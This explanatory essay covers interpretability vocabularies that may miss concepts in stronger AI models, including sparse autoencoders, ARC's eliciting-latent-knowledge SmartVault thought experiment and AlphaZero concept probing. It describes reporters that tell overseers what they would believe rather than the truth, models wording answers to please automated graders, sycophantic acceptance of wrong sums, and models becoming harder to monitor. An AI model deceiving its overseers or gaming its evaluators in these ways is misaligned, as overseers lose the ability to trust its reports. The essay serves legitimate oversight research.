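# Concepts in stronger AI models that interpretability vocabularies from weaker models lack

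## How researchers name what a model represents, and how a name can be missing

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. Much of it relies on a vocabulary, which is a long list of features that the model represents internally, each with a short description such as "text in French" or "mention of a dog". Researchers build the list from one particular model. A concept is any unit of knowledge that a person or a model can use to tell situations apart or to solve a task, and a more capable model might form concepts that are not on the list. Human language might have no word for some of them. Someone who studied the stronger model with the old vocabulary would see only the familiar part of what it represents, and could easily mistake that part for the whole.

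Reading a model's internals matters more as the other main source of evidence, the model's written reasoning, becomes less complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. For example, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, competition mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that take about 6 minutes.

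### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer of the network, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. These lists, called activations, contain a lot of information about the text and what the model will do with it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot interpret the raw numbers by reading them.

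The obvious approach is to interpret the numbers one at a time. Each number is the value of one unit, called a neuron, and a researcher can collect the texts or images on which that value is highest and look for what they have in common. Often they have nothing obvious in common. For example, a well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

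The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Most of this work assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation moves further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a model uses more features than that, some directions have to overlap, and a reading along one direction also picks up part of the features that overlap with it. This effect is called interference. Superposition still works tolerably well as long as only a few features are present at once.

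Shi and colleagues give an example with three features and only two neurons to represent them. Feature A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the other two. A text that contains only A, at strength 2, produces the activation (2, 0). The dot product of that activation with each direction is 2 for A, −1 for B and −1 for C. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only A = 2, which is correct. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, since the first goes up for A and down for B and C, and the second goes up for B and down for C. The procedure can fail when a text contains more than one feature. A text with A at strength 2 and B at strength 1 produces (1.5, 0.87), from which the procedure recovers A = 1.5 and misses B. If all three features are equally strong, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no method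 can distinguish the two texts by their activations.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes that superposition is why neurons are hard to read, and argues that the early examples came from flaws in old architectures and from weak tools. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. In Qwen3-32B, a more recent language model, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (which count a neuron's positive and negative values separately) have one main job. Cammarata concedes that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, so it is hard to compare with the older one. If the claim is correct, researchers could use the neurons themselves as a complete list of what the model represents, but their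 descriptions of those neurons could still leave things out.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers who accept superposition mostly try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the model under study, the subject model. The SAE's encoder takes one activation and computes a value for each of many latents, and most of these values are zero. Its decoder has a direction for each latent, multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds the results. The sum should be close to the original activation. The latents and their directions together are called the dictionary, which in practice can hold from thousands to many millions of latents.

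Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = (squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the latent values)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second favours explanations that use few latents, and the number λ sets how heavily that preference counts. (Some versions drop the second term and simply cap the number of latents that may be active at once.)

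Take again the text with A at strength 2 and B at strength 1, whose activation is (1.5, 0.87), and a dictionary whose three latents match the three directions. Here are three sets of latent values that an encoder might produce for it:

| Latent values (A, B, C) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | (1.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
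| (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.25 |

The first two rows both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so only the sparsity term separates them, and it favors the true one. If λ is ten times larger, the row that leaves B out has the lowest loss of the three. An SAE trades completeness against simplicity, and it drops weak features first. Rare features may also be left out, because training averages the loss over a large body of text, and a latent for something that hardly ever occurs lowers that average very little.

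A feature can drop out in this way and barely lower the dictionary's explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. Suppose the dictionary has latents for A and B only. Out of 1,000 texts, 999 contain either A or B, about half each, and one contains C. Each feature has strength 2 wherever it appears. On the text with C, both latents are zero and the reconstruction fails completely, but explained variance over the whole set is still about 0.999.

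High scores can mislead for another reason. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

### From latent to label

A latent starts as an unlabeled position in a list. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the subject model, record the latent's value at every token, and collect the passages where the value is highest, with the relevant tokens highlighted. If the top passages are a recipe for bouillabaisse, a ferry timetable and a football report, and "Marseille" is the highlighted word in each, the label will probably be "Marseille". People used to write these labels by hand, but now another language model, called the explainer model, usually writes them. Researchers then test each label by measuring how well it predicts where the latent is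 active in new text, though this kind of test has problems. A dictionary and its labels together make up a vocabulary.

The name a feature gets depends heavily on what the labeller can see. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have several unrelated functions. A closer look showed that it often fired when the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. AISI's research agenda *Interpretability* notes more broadly that describing features relies heavily on highlighted tokens, and that it is unclear whether this approach would work for models that do much of their reasoning in their internal state without producing tokens.

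Knowing when a latent is active is different from knowing what it does. Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it. To find out what a latent does, a researcher has to change its value and see whether the model's behaviour changes as one would expect from its label.

### Three ways to miss a concept

The first kind of failure is a missing entry, where the model has a concept but the dictionary has no latent for it. For example, a model that audits company accounts might learn to recognise when several firms pass money in a circle over many months to inflate their turnover. The dictionary comes from an older model and has latents for invoices, transfers between companies and round sums. These are all correctly active on the suspicious accounts, but nothing in the readout shows that the money is moving in a circle. A new or larger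 dictionary could fix this.

With a wrong label, by contrast, the latent exists but the label names something more familiar. Suppose an assistant model has a latent that is active whenever the model words an answer to satisfy an automated grader. If the passages that activate it most strongly are also courteous, the explainer model may label it "polite, formal language". A larger dictionary will not correct that label, but giving the explainer model better evidence might, such as polite passages where the latent is inactive.

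The last possibility is a missing human concept, where the dictionary has the latent but people have no word or idea that fits it. For example, a weather model might have a latent that is active on a few hundred pressure maps from different seasons and continents. Setting the latent to zero spoils the three-day forecast, so the model evidently uses it, yet meteorologists who study the maps see no common pattern. The right label would be "unknown", but an explainer model that has to give a label will probably give a different one, which makes the failure look the same as an ordinary wrong label.

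This last problem would remain even without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in sentences and another to rebuild the activation from those sentences alone. Their method has no fixed list, so strictly speaking no entries can be missing, but whatever the activation contains still has to be put into words.

### The worry in five premises

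Every vocabulary has holes, and most of them presumably do no harm. The worry about stronger models is more specific. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model describes the world, and an ontology gap exists where concepts in one ontology have no counterpart in another. The worry is that progress in AI opens such a gap between models and the people who inspect them. It rests on five premises:

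1. A more capable model forms new concepts.
2. A vocabulary built on weaker models lacks them.
3. The tools give no warning that anything is missing.
4. The missing concepts matter for safety.
5. After a sudden gain in capability, the gap opens faster than researchers can rebuild the vocabulary.

The eight cases that follow test these premises, and the importance of the gap depends on which ones hold. If only the fifth is false, the gap creates maintenance work that researchers have time to do, since each new model needs a new dictionary. If the fourth is false, the missing concepts are of little more than scientific interest. If the third is false, researchers at least know when to stop trusting their readings.

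*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay, expects advanced AI to change concepts of everyday objects little, since there may be no better way to sort dogs from other things than by the features people already use. It expects more change in theoretical and mathematical concepts. People have replaced the physics of the ancient Greeks several times, while the Greek concept of a dog has served well enough, and a system better at science than humans would presumably keep replacing its theories. Some concepts exist only for the sake of an activity, as "pawn" does for chess, and the essay expects an advanced system to invent many of these for activities that people have never thought about. The essay argues by analogy and offers no experimental evidence, but it suggests that a vocabulary could stay accurate about dogs and tables while becoming badly outdated on mathematics.

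The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Loss of Oversight* report of May 2026 disagreed about the extent and impact of non-human concepts, according to Jordan Taylor's summary. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning (training by reward), and whether such changes make it harder to build good tools for reading the model afterwards. These measurements would provide direct evidence about the second premise.

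AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* gives general support for the third. It lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties of today's models that may not last, and warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties. This problem concerns what developers measure, so better measurement could in principle address it.

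The fourth and fifth premises start with the least support. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a system with a safety rule about human beings that later stops representing the world in terms of human beings, so that nobody can say what the rule will make it do. The essay also suggests that new concepts could arrive suddenly and break a previously working translator between the model's terms and human ones. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, built a thought experiment around such a translator. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable had weakened since May, some faster than they had anticipated. Their finding concerns oversight in general and doesn't establish how fast concepts change.

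### Whether a model's thinking divides into features at all

All five premises presuppose that a complete list of a model's features exists. Some interpretability researchers, including some who build SAEs, doubt this. They distinguish the weak claim that models represent many features as directions, which now has considerable evidence, from the strong feature hypothesis. The strong hypothesis adds that models represent everything this way, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand in isolation. A large enough dictionary would completely describe a model only if the strong hypothesis were true, and only then could anyone hope to establish that the model is safe by checking each feature.

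One objection is that the world is not divided into simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a bundle of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or part of "dog". Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. Six latents would describe it correctly, but a larger dictionary might learn nine, one for each combination, which would be a longer and worse description of the same model. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for each text in its training data, which would explain nothing. The same difficulty underlies feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as a dictionary grows.

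Another objection concerns quantities that are part of the model's computation rather than the text. A programmer's loop, for example, uses a counter to track how many times it has run. If a model contains something similar, the counter may do a simple job, but a labeller would find nothing in common among the passages where its value is highest. The labeller would have to understand the procedure before they could name the counter.

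The deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representation, where some part of a system stands for a thing, from tacit representation, where the system only behaves as if it had the knowledge. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search through many thousands of continuations came out slightly better, yet there may be no part of the program that represents the reason for the choice. The same could hold for goals. An animal can pursue the survival of its offspring through many separate habits, none of which represents that aim.

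If important knowledge in language models is tacit in this sense, then some concepts have no latent in any dictionary, however large. Such a concept would look like a missing entry, but the standard repair, a larger dictionary, would not add it. Dictionaries would still be useful for finding examples of what a model represents. A researcher who finds a latent for deceiving the user has learned something even if the dictionary is incomplete, but failing to find one does not show that the model does not deceive.

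Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to take models apart completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could work on directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term effort to decompose networks into interpretable components. Lindsey gives largely practical reasons, to do with urgent safety work, so the shift is weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. Anthropic's team now considers methods that inspect activations directly more urgent than before, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

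## The SmartVault thought experiment: translating a stronger predictor's model into human terms

Without listing everything a model represents, researchers can still try to answer particular questions, for example by training a second network to read the model's activations and report what they imply. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines that plan for a model that understands the world much better than its users do. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report information that it uses internally but that its normal output does not reveal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work in the worst case, however the model reasoned, and their search for one led them to the ontology gap.

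### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

An AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery. To choose its actions, the system uses a predictor, a network that takes the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

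Some sequences look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of the room in front of the camera. In both cases, the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor has to account for the fake or the picture to predict that video correctly, so the information that something is wrong must be somewhere in its activations. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system searching for plans that look good on every camera.

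The owner wants to ask, "Is the diamond still in the room?" So the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They train it on scenarios that people can follow completely, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

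### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, called nodes, with probabilities for their values and arrows that show which variables depend on which. Given the start of the video and the actions, the predictor infers the likely values of its other nodes and then the rest of the video. The human has a different net, with nodes such as "where the diamond is".

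A direct translator converts the values of the predictor's nodes into values for the human's nodes. Suppose the predictor has no node for the diamond, only a node for each point in space recording what is there. The translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, sets the human's diamond node to "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country", and uses that value to answer questions.

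A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If a picture in front of the camera would fool that person, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

In the training scenarios, people understand everything that happens, so their beliefs are true. The simulator and the translator therefore give identical answers and get identical scores. If the training answers contain mistakes, the simulator scores higher. For example, if people got 20 of 10,000 questions wrong, a perfect simulator would reproduce the mistakes and score 10,000, while a perfect translator would score 9,980.

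Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The model may have learned to predict whether code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, a training method that selects only for capable behaviour may produce a model with either goal. Such a method therefore cannot guarantee an honest model, even with perfect feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model simulates the evaluator. For perfect feedback, the theorem does not estimate how often training would go wrong. It also does not rule out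 methods that examine the inside of a model, where a translator and a simulator differ.

### How "diamond" drops out of the best model

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a situation where it would fail. The first proposals are attempts to collect examples that a human simulator answers incorrectly.

Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the video with what really happened. The camera's software might have 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore gets the label wrong. But a reporter could get every label right by simulating a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses, and it would still fail once the vault's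 AI used a weakness that depends on physics no human knows.

Better human science would solve that problem. AI assistants could help people learn the new physics, and a human operator could then stage such attacks and label them correctly. But gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may learn faster than human scientists do. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may cost far less to train than a system that can explain to people why they fold that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method for making the system honest that adds little to the cost of training, because some developers would skip an expensive one. On a similar budget, human science might never catch up with the predictor.

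People could perhaps use gradient descent to improve their own model of the world. Imitative generalization searches over possible changes to that model, estimates how well people would predict the videos after adopting each change, and picks the one that gives the best predictions. People then do not have to discover the new theory themselves. If the theory adds facts about transistors but leaves the concepts of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, people can use it to label the difficult attacks.

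But the search selects only for good predictions, so it may not preserve those familiar nodes. The model that predicts best may have no node for a diamond, or it may keep the node but change its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a model could predict the camera's pictures extremely well and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an "ontology mismatch", and the task of finding how the two models correspond "ontology identification".

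"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several forms the mismatch might take. The model might work at a lower level than people do, representing atoms where people think of solid objects. This case makes for good examples, but the paper considers it unlikely and relatively easy to deal with, since people could follow how the atoms make up the objects. The model might also work at a higher level, for example by predicting the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes or wants.

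The authors are most afraid of a "messy" mismatch, in which the model's concepts are neither higher nor lower than human ones, and a person might not recognise them as concepts. Rules of thumb about how to think could be mixed up with beliefs about the world, or the model could use a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no levels. As evidence they point to the language models of 2021, in which researchers recognised some structures but not many others. This is weak evidence, since poor tools would have produced the same impression, and the authors themselves consider it plausible that AI will turn out to think in familiar terms. (A theory called natural abstractions predicts that it will.)

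### The complexity argument

If no training data can separate the two reporters, developers could still favour the translator for some property other than its answers. Simplicity is an obvious candidate. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Training could therefore minimise

loss = (errors on the training questions) + λ × (size of the reporter)

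with λ as the weight of the penalty, as before. Neither reporter makes errors, so the smaller one wins.

Suppose that the human model consists of 1,000 concepts and 10,000 connections between them, that each takes one unit to write down, and that the procedure for reasoning with them and for reading the video takes another 1,000. The simulator then costs 12,000 units, whatever the predictor is like. The translator needs 1,000 definitions. If the predictor works in nearly human terms, a definition can be as short as "the diamond is in the room if nodes 38 and 187 have the same value", which might take 2 units. The further the predictor's terms are from human ones, the longer the definitions become:

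| The predictor's terms | Units per definition | Direct translator | Human simulator | Smaller reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 2 | 2,000 | 12,000 | Translator |
| Molecules | 8 | 8,000 | 12,000 | Translator |
| Atoms | 20 | 20,000 | 12,000 | Simulator |
| Quantum fields | 50 | 50,000 | 12,000 | Simulator |

Once the average definition takes more than 12 units, the penalty selects the reporter that it was supposed to prevent.

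Developers could ask only about the diamond. A reporter that answers just that question needs one definition, while a simulator still needs most of the human model, because people draw on much of what they know when they judge a scene. This moves the turning point from 12 units per definition to roughly 12,000. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this option would also fail with a large enough predictor. They concede that the physical example has a limit because the physical world is finitely complex, but they expect other differences in abstraction to have the same effect.

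The simulator could also need fewer units than the table assumes. A language model trained on human writing already contains a lot of information about what people would say, and a reporter attached to it could use that information without storing its own copy. If this reduced the simulator to 1,500 units, it would win in every row.

The argument applies to gains in capability because the human model stays the same size while predictors grow. Each row of the table could be a new generation of the same system, with a newly trained reporter. All four reporters would get perfect scores on the training questions, but those from the atoms row onwards would report what people would believe instead of what is true. The change is also abrupt, since training selects the translator at 11.9 units per definition and the simulator at 12.1. A small gain in capability could therefore end honest reporting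 without lowering the score, which would make the premises about missing warnings and sudden gains more credible. Christiano and colleagues have this timing in mind when they insist on the worst case, since a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave little time to develop another. However, real training finds only a roughly minimal network, and the argument does not establish whether, or how fast, definitions lengthen as models improve.

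Other penalties look more promising, such as one on computing time. A simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, while a translator can look up results the predictor has already computed, so this penalty might favour the translator more as the predictor grows. It fails if the training questions need only easy reasoning, because the simulator's time is then fixed as well.

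Developers could also penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond, but the simulator usually needs the finished video. Christiano and colleagues found an exception in which a skilled robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter penalised for waiting can answer "safe" at that point.

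The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals in January and February 2022, according to its *ELK prize results*, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. ARC also published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of the entries.

One group of proposals would reward a reporter for giving different answers about situations that look the same on camera, which a simulator normally cannot do. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Another proposal relied on continuity, penalizing a reporter whose answers switch suddenly between similar situations. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth attempt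 it goes up between two frames. A translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", so the penalty should expose it. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" changes the activations very little but changes the facts they describe a lot.

Several of the counterexamples again assume that simulating a human is simpler and faster than translating. They describe how a proposal could fail, which is enough to disqualify it under ARC's rules, but they are not evidence that an actual network would fail that way.

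### A familiar concept in an unfamiliar model

In the SmartVault thought experiment, people understand what it means for a diamond to be in a room, and the predictor has information about whether it is there, but nobody can find that information among the predictor's nodes. The problem is different when humans lack the concept itself, because even a perfect translator would have no human term for it.

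Christiano and colleagues set that second problem aside. They aim for narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. If a thief disables the camera using unknown physics, the reporter has to say that the diamond is gone, but it does not have to explain the physics. Similarly, an AI that attributes a flu outbreak to viruses need not explain viruses to users who believe in miasma, or bad air. The AI's concepts may still be very different from the users' concepts. An AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields might represent nothing that stays the same from one minute to the next. If someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, it should still say yes, unless somebody has swapped the chair for a copy.

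"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow answers may be enough for safety. People could use them to make sure they stay alive, healthy and free to learn, and leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. If this is right, concepts that people lack matter less for safety than familiar concepts that their tools can no longer find in stronger models.

A reporter that translates the predictor's model into human terms may still mislead, because a familiar question can have a misleading answer in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose an AI surgeon turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog starves because it cannot live on any food on Earth, yet "yes" seems the right answer to "Is the dog healthy?" because every organ works. The same operation on a diamond would not harm anything its owner cares about. The reporter could answer "unclear" in strange cases, but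 it would have to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to recognise that the dog is such a case and the diamond is unharmed. Owners who have never heard of left- and right-handed molecules could not have put this into the training data.

The theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes that the developers and the model share the same set of variables, so it does not cover an ontology gap. Even without that gap, training on behaviour alone does not guarantee honesty. The paper also raises the question of what an honest answer would be when a question refers to something that has no counterpart in the model.

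### Whether people would recognise the right translation

Christiano and colleagues see some hope for ontology identification because a finished model may be much easier to understand than to discover. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the program and a viewer in which we can watch ourselves walking around. Discovering the program's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program running in front of us, we could look for the parts that correspond to people and chairs, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. This might take only a few years.

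If people can recognise the right match, developers could use their judgement to train a reporter. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this hope as unsatisfying because it lacks an account of what people would check. The report says ontology identification could make up either 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, and tentatively attributes the rest to networks that run an internal learning or search process. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

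The right translation might not stand out, because many wrong ones could also fit a finite set of human answers. One of them might connect the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs and adjust the other words until every training answer came out true. Larger predictors allow more of these accidental matches. Correct answers are therefore not enough, and researchers also need evidence about what each part of the network does.

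Some critics conclude that ELK reduces to one of two other problems. If the aim is to find out what is really happening in the vault, ELK amounts to automating science. If the aim is to find out what the predictor's internal state implies, right or wrong, it amounts to automating interpretability, which they consider the more sensible goal. Interpretability experts would describe parts of the predictor, large and small, and developers would train the reporter on those descriptions. The reporter would also follow the predictor through training and record each concept when it first appears, so that people can trace later, more complicated versions back to it. This would work best if concepts change gradually. A sudden reorganisation of the predictor's concepts, like the one the fifth premise of the worry assumes, could interrupt the record at the point when people need it.

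Christiano and colleagues also consider the two problems very close. If a single neuron represented the presence of the diamond, an interpretability researcher and a trained reporter would both find it easily. The problem is hard when the human concept is a very complicated function of the activations. A complicated enough function can produce almost any pattern, so a researcher who uses one to find "diamond" may have invented it. ARC now works on a kind of interpretability. In *returning to arc* (2026), its executive director describes the current agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect and address misalignment.

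### Experiments on language models

Most experiments on ELK use probes. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of activations, that scores some property, such as whether a statement is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and three colleagues, introduced contrast-consistent search, which finds a probe without using human answers. The method presents each question to the model once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to about one and are not both close to one half. A probe for truth would meet these conditions, but so would a probe for what people would say, so the method does not by itself rule out a human simulator.

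Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which the truth and the model's output differ. They trained a separate version of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, 96 versions in all. Each version answers correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum in a Bob prompt only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

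They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best type of probe reached 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

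(The exact figure is 75%; the numbers above are rounded.) Probes on the middle and later layers both fit the training examples, but those on the middle layers tended to find the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. This is a small, real version of the choice between a translator and a simulator. Probes also recovered a larger share of the gap in more capable models. If the complexity argument is right, that share should fall at some point as models become more capable, but the largest of these models had only 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and their concepts of addition were presumably much like ours.

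Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without finding the right answer. They recorded how the probes at all layers responded to Alice's easy questions and flagged any question on which the responses looked unusual. Their best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95 on the same scale. If translation failed, people could at least use such a warning to decide when to distrust a reading. But the detectors were built from probes for familiar concepts, so they might miss a problem that involves none of those concepts.

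*MechELK* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders with probes and interventions on activations, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's latent knowledge. The persona has access to the model's internal states, so no outside network has to learn to decode them, but their contents still have to be expressed in human words.

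Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, change the training feedback instead. They give a model flawed feedback together with a description of the flaw, then tell the model that its evaluator no longer has that flaw. In one test, the model had to check one-digit sums while the training reward favoured agreement with the user. It accepted 47.9% of wrong answers after ordinary training and an average of 21.6% with the new method, which worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. The method also depends on the model having a usable concept of a better evaluator, which is easy to convey for one-digit sums but much harder for an evaluator who would notice things that no human could.

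All these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know, such as sums, the locations of cities and the tone of reviews. Mallen and colleagues explain that if they used questions human experts can't answer, they would have no correct answers to score the probes against. The results are therefore evidence that a method can find the truth when the model and its users share the relevant concepts, but they don't test the case where the predictor's model has no node for the diamond. In 2026, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to problems such as deception and jailbreaks, which have public benchmarks.

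## AlphaZero: chess concepts that grandmasters did not have

Christiano and colleagues set aside the case in which people lack a concept altogether. Chess is a good place to look for examples, because computers have played better than the best humans for decades, players have been writing down what they know for centuries, and a strong program can check whether an unfamiliar idea works.

Much of this research uses AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore many continuations before choosing a move.

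### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* to test whether the network, which taught itself chess, had learned concepts that humans use. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose code contains formulas for ideas such as king safety and piece mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training, and tested them on new positions.

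AlphaZero's network contained many human chess concepts. Probes explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position from the tenth of the network's 20 main layers onwards. Probes on an untrained network did badly, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute something close to that score. It also learned roughly the piece values that beginners learn from books.

Many of these concepts became readable within a short period starting around step 32,000 of a million training steps. This is some evidence that a network can acquire a group of concepts quickly, as the fifth premise of the worry assumes. However, these concepts were all familiar, and the network was still a weak player.

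The later layers were harder to explain. The probes' accuracy usually stopped rising after about the tenth layer, and for a few concepts, such as threats, it fell. In the journal version of the study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select moves or compute features not on their list. They also split the activations into components without using human concepts, and could not explain most of the components in later layers.

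### Looking for what only the machine knows

A second group, including several of the same researchers, looked for concepts that were not on the list. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses M for the knowledge encoded in the machine and H for human knowledge. Probes for human concepts can find the overlap, M ∩ H. The group targeted M − H, the machine-encoded knowledge that humans lack.

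A machine can play chess better than people because it calculates more, applies known concepts in new ways, or uses concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues exclude pure calculation and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. M − H therefore includes new uses of familiar concepts, which makes it considerably broader than the set of concepts that people lack.

To find out where in the network to look for these concepts, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between grandmasters. They fed both sets into AlphaZero's network and, at several layers, computed the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them.

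| Where the rank was computed | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The positions themselves (input) | 730 | 728 | −2 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | +412 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | +2 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | +227 |

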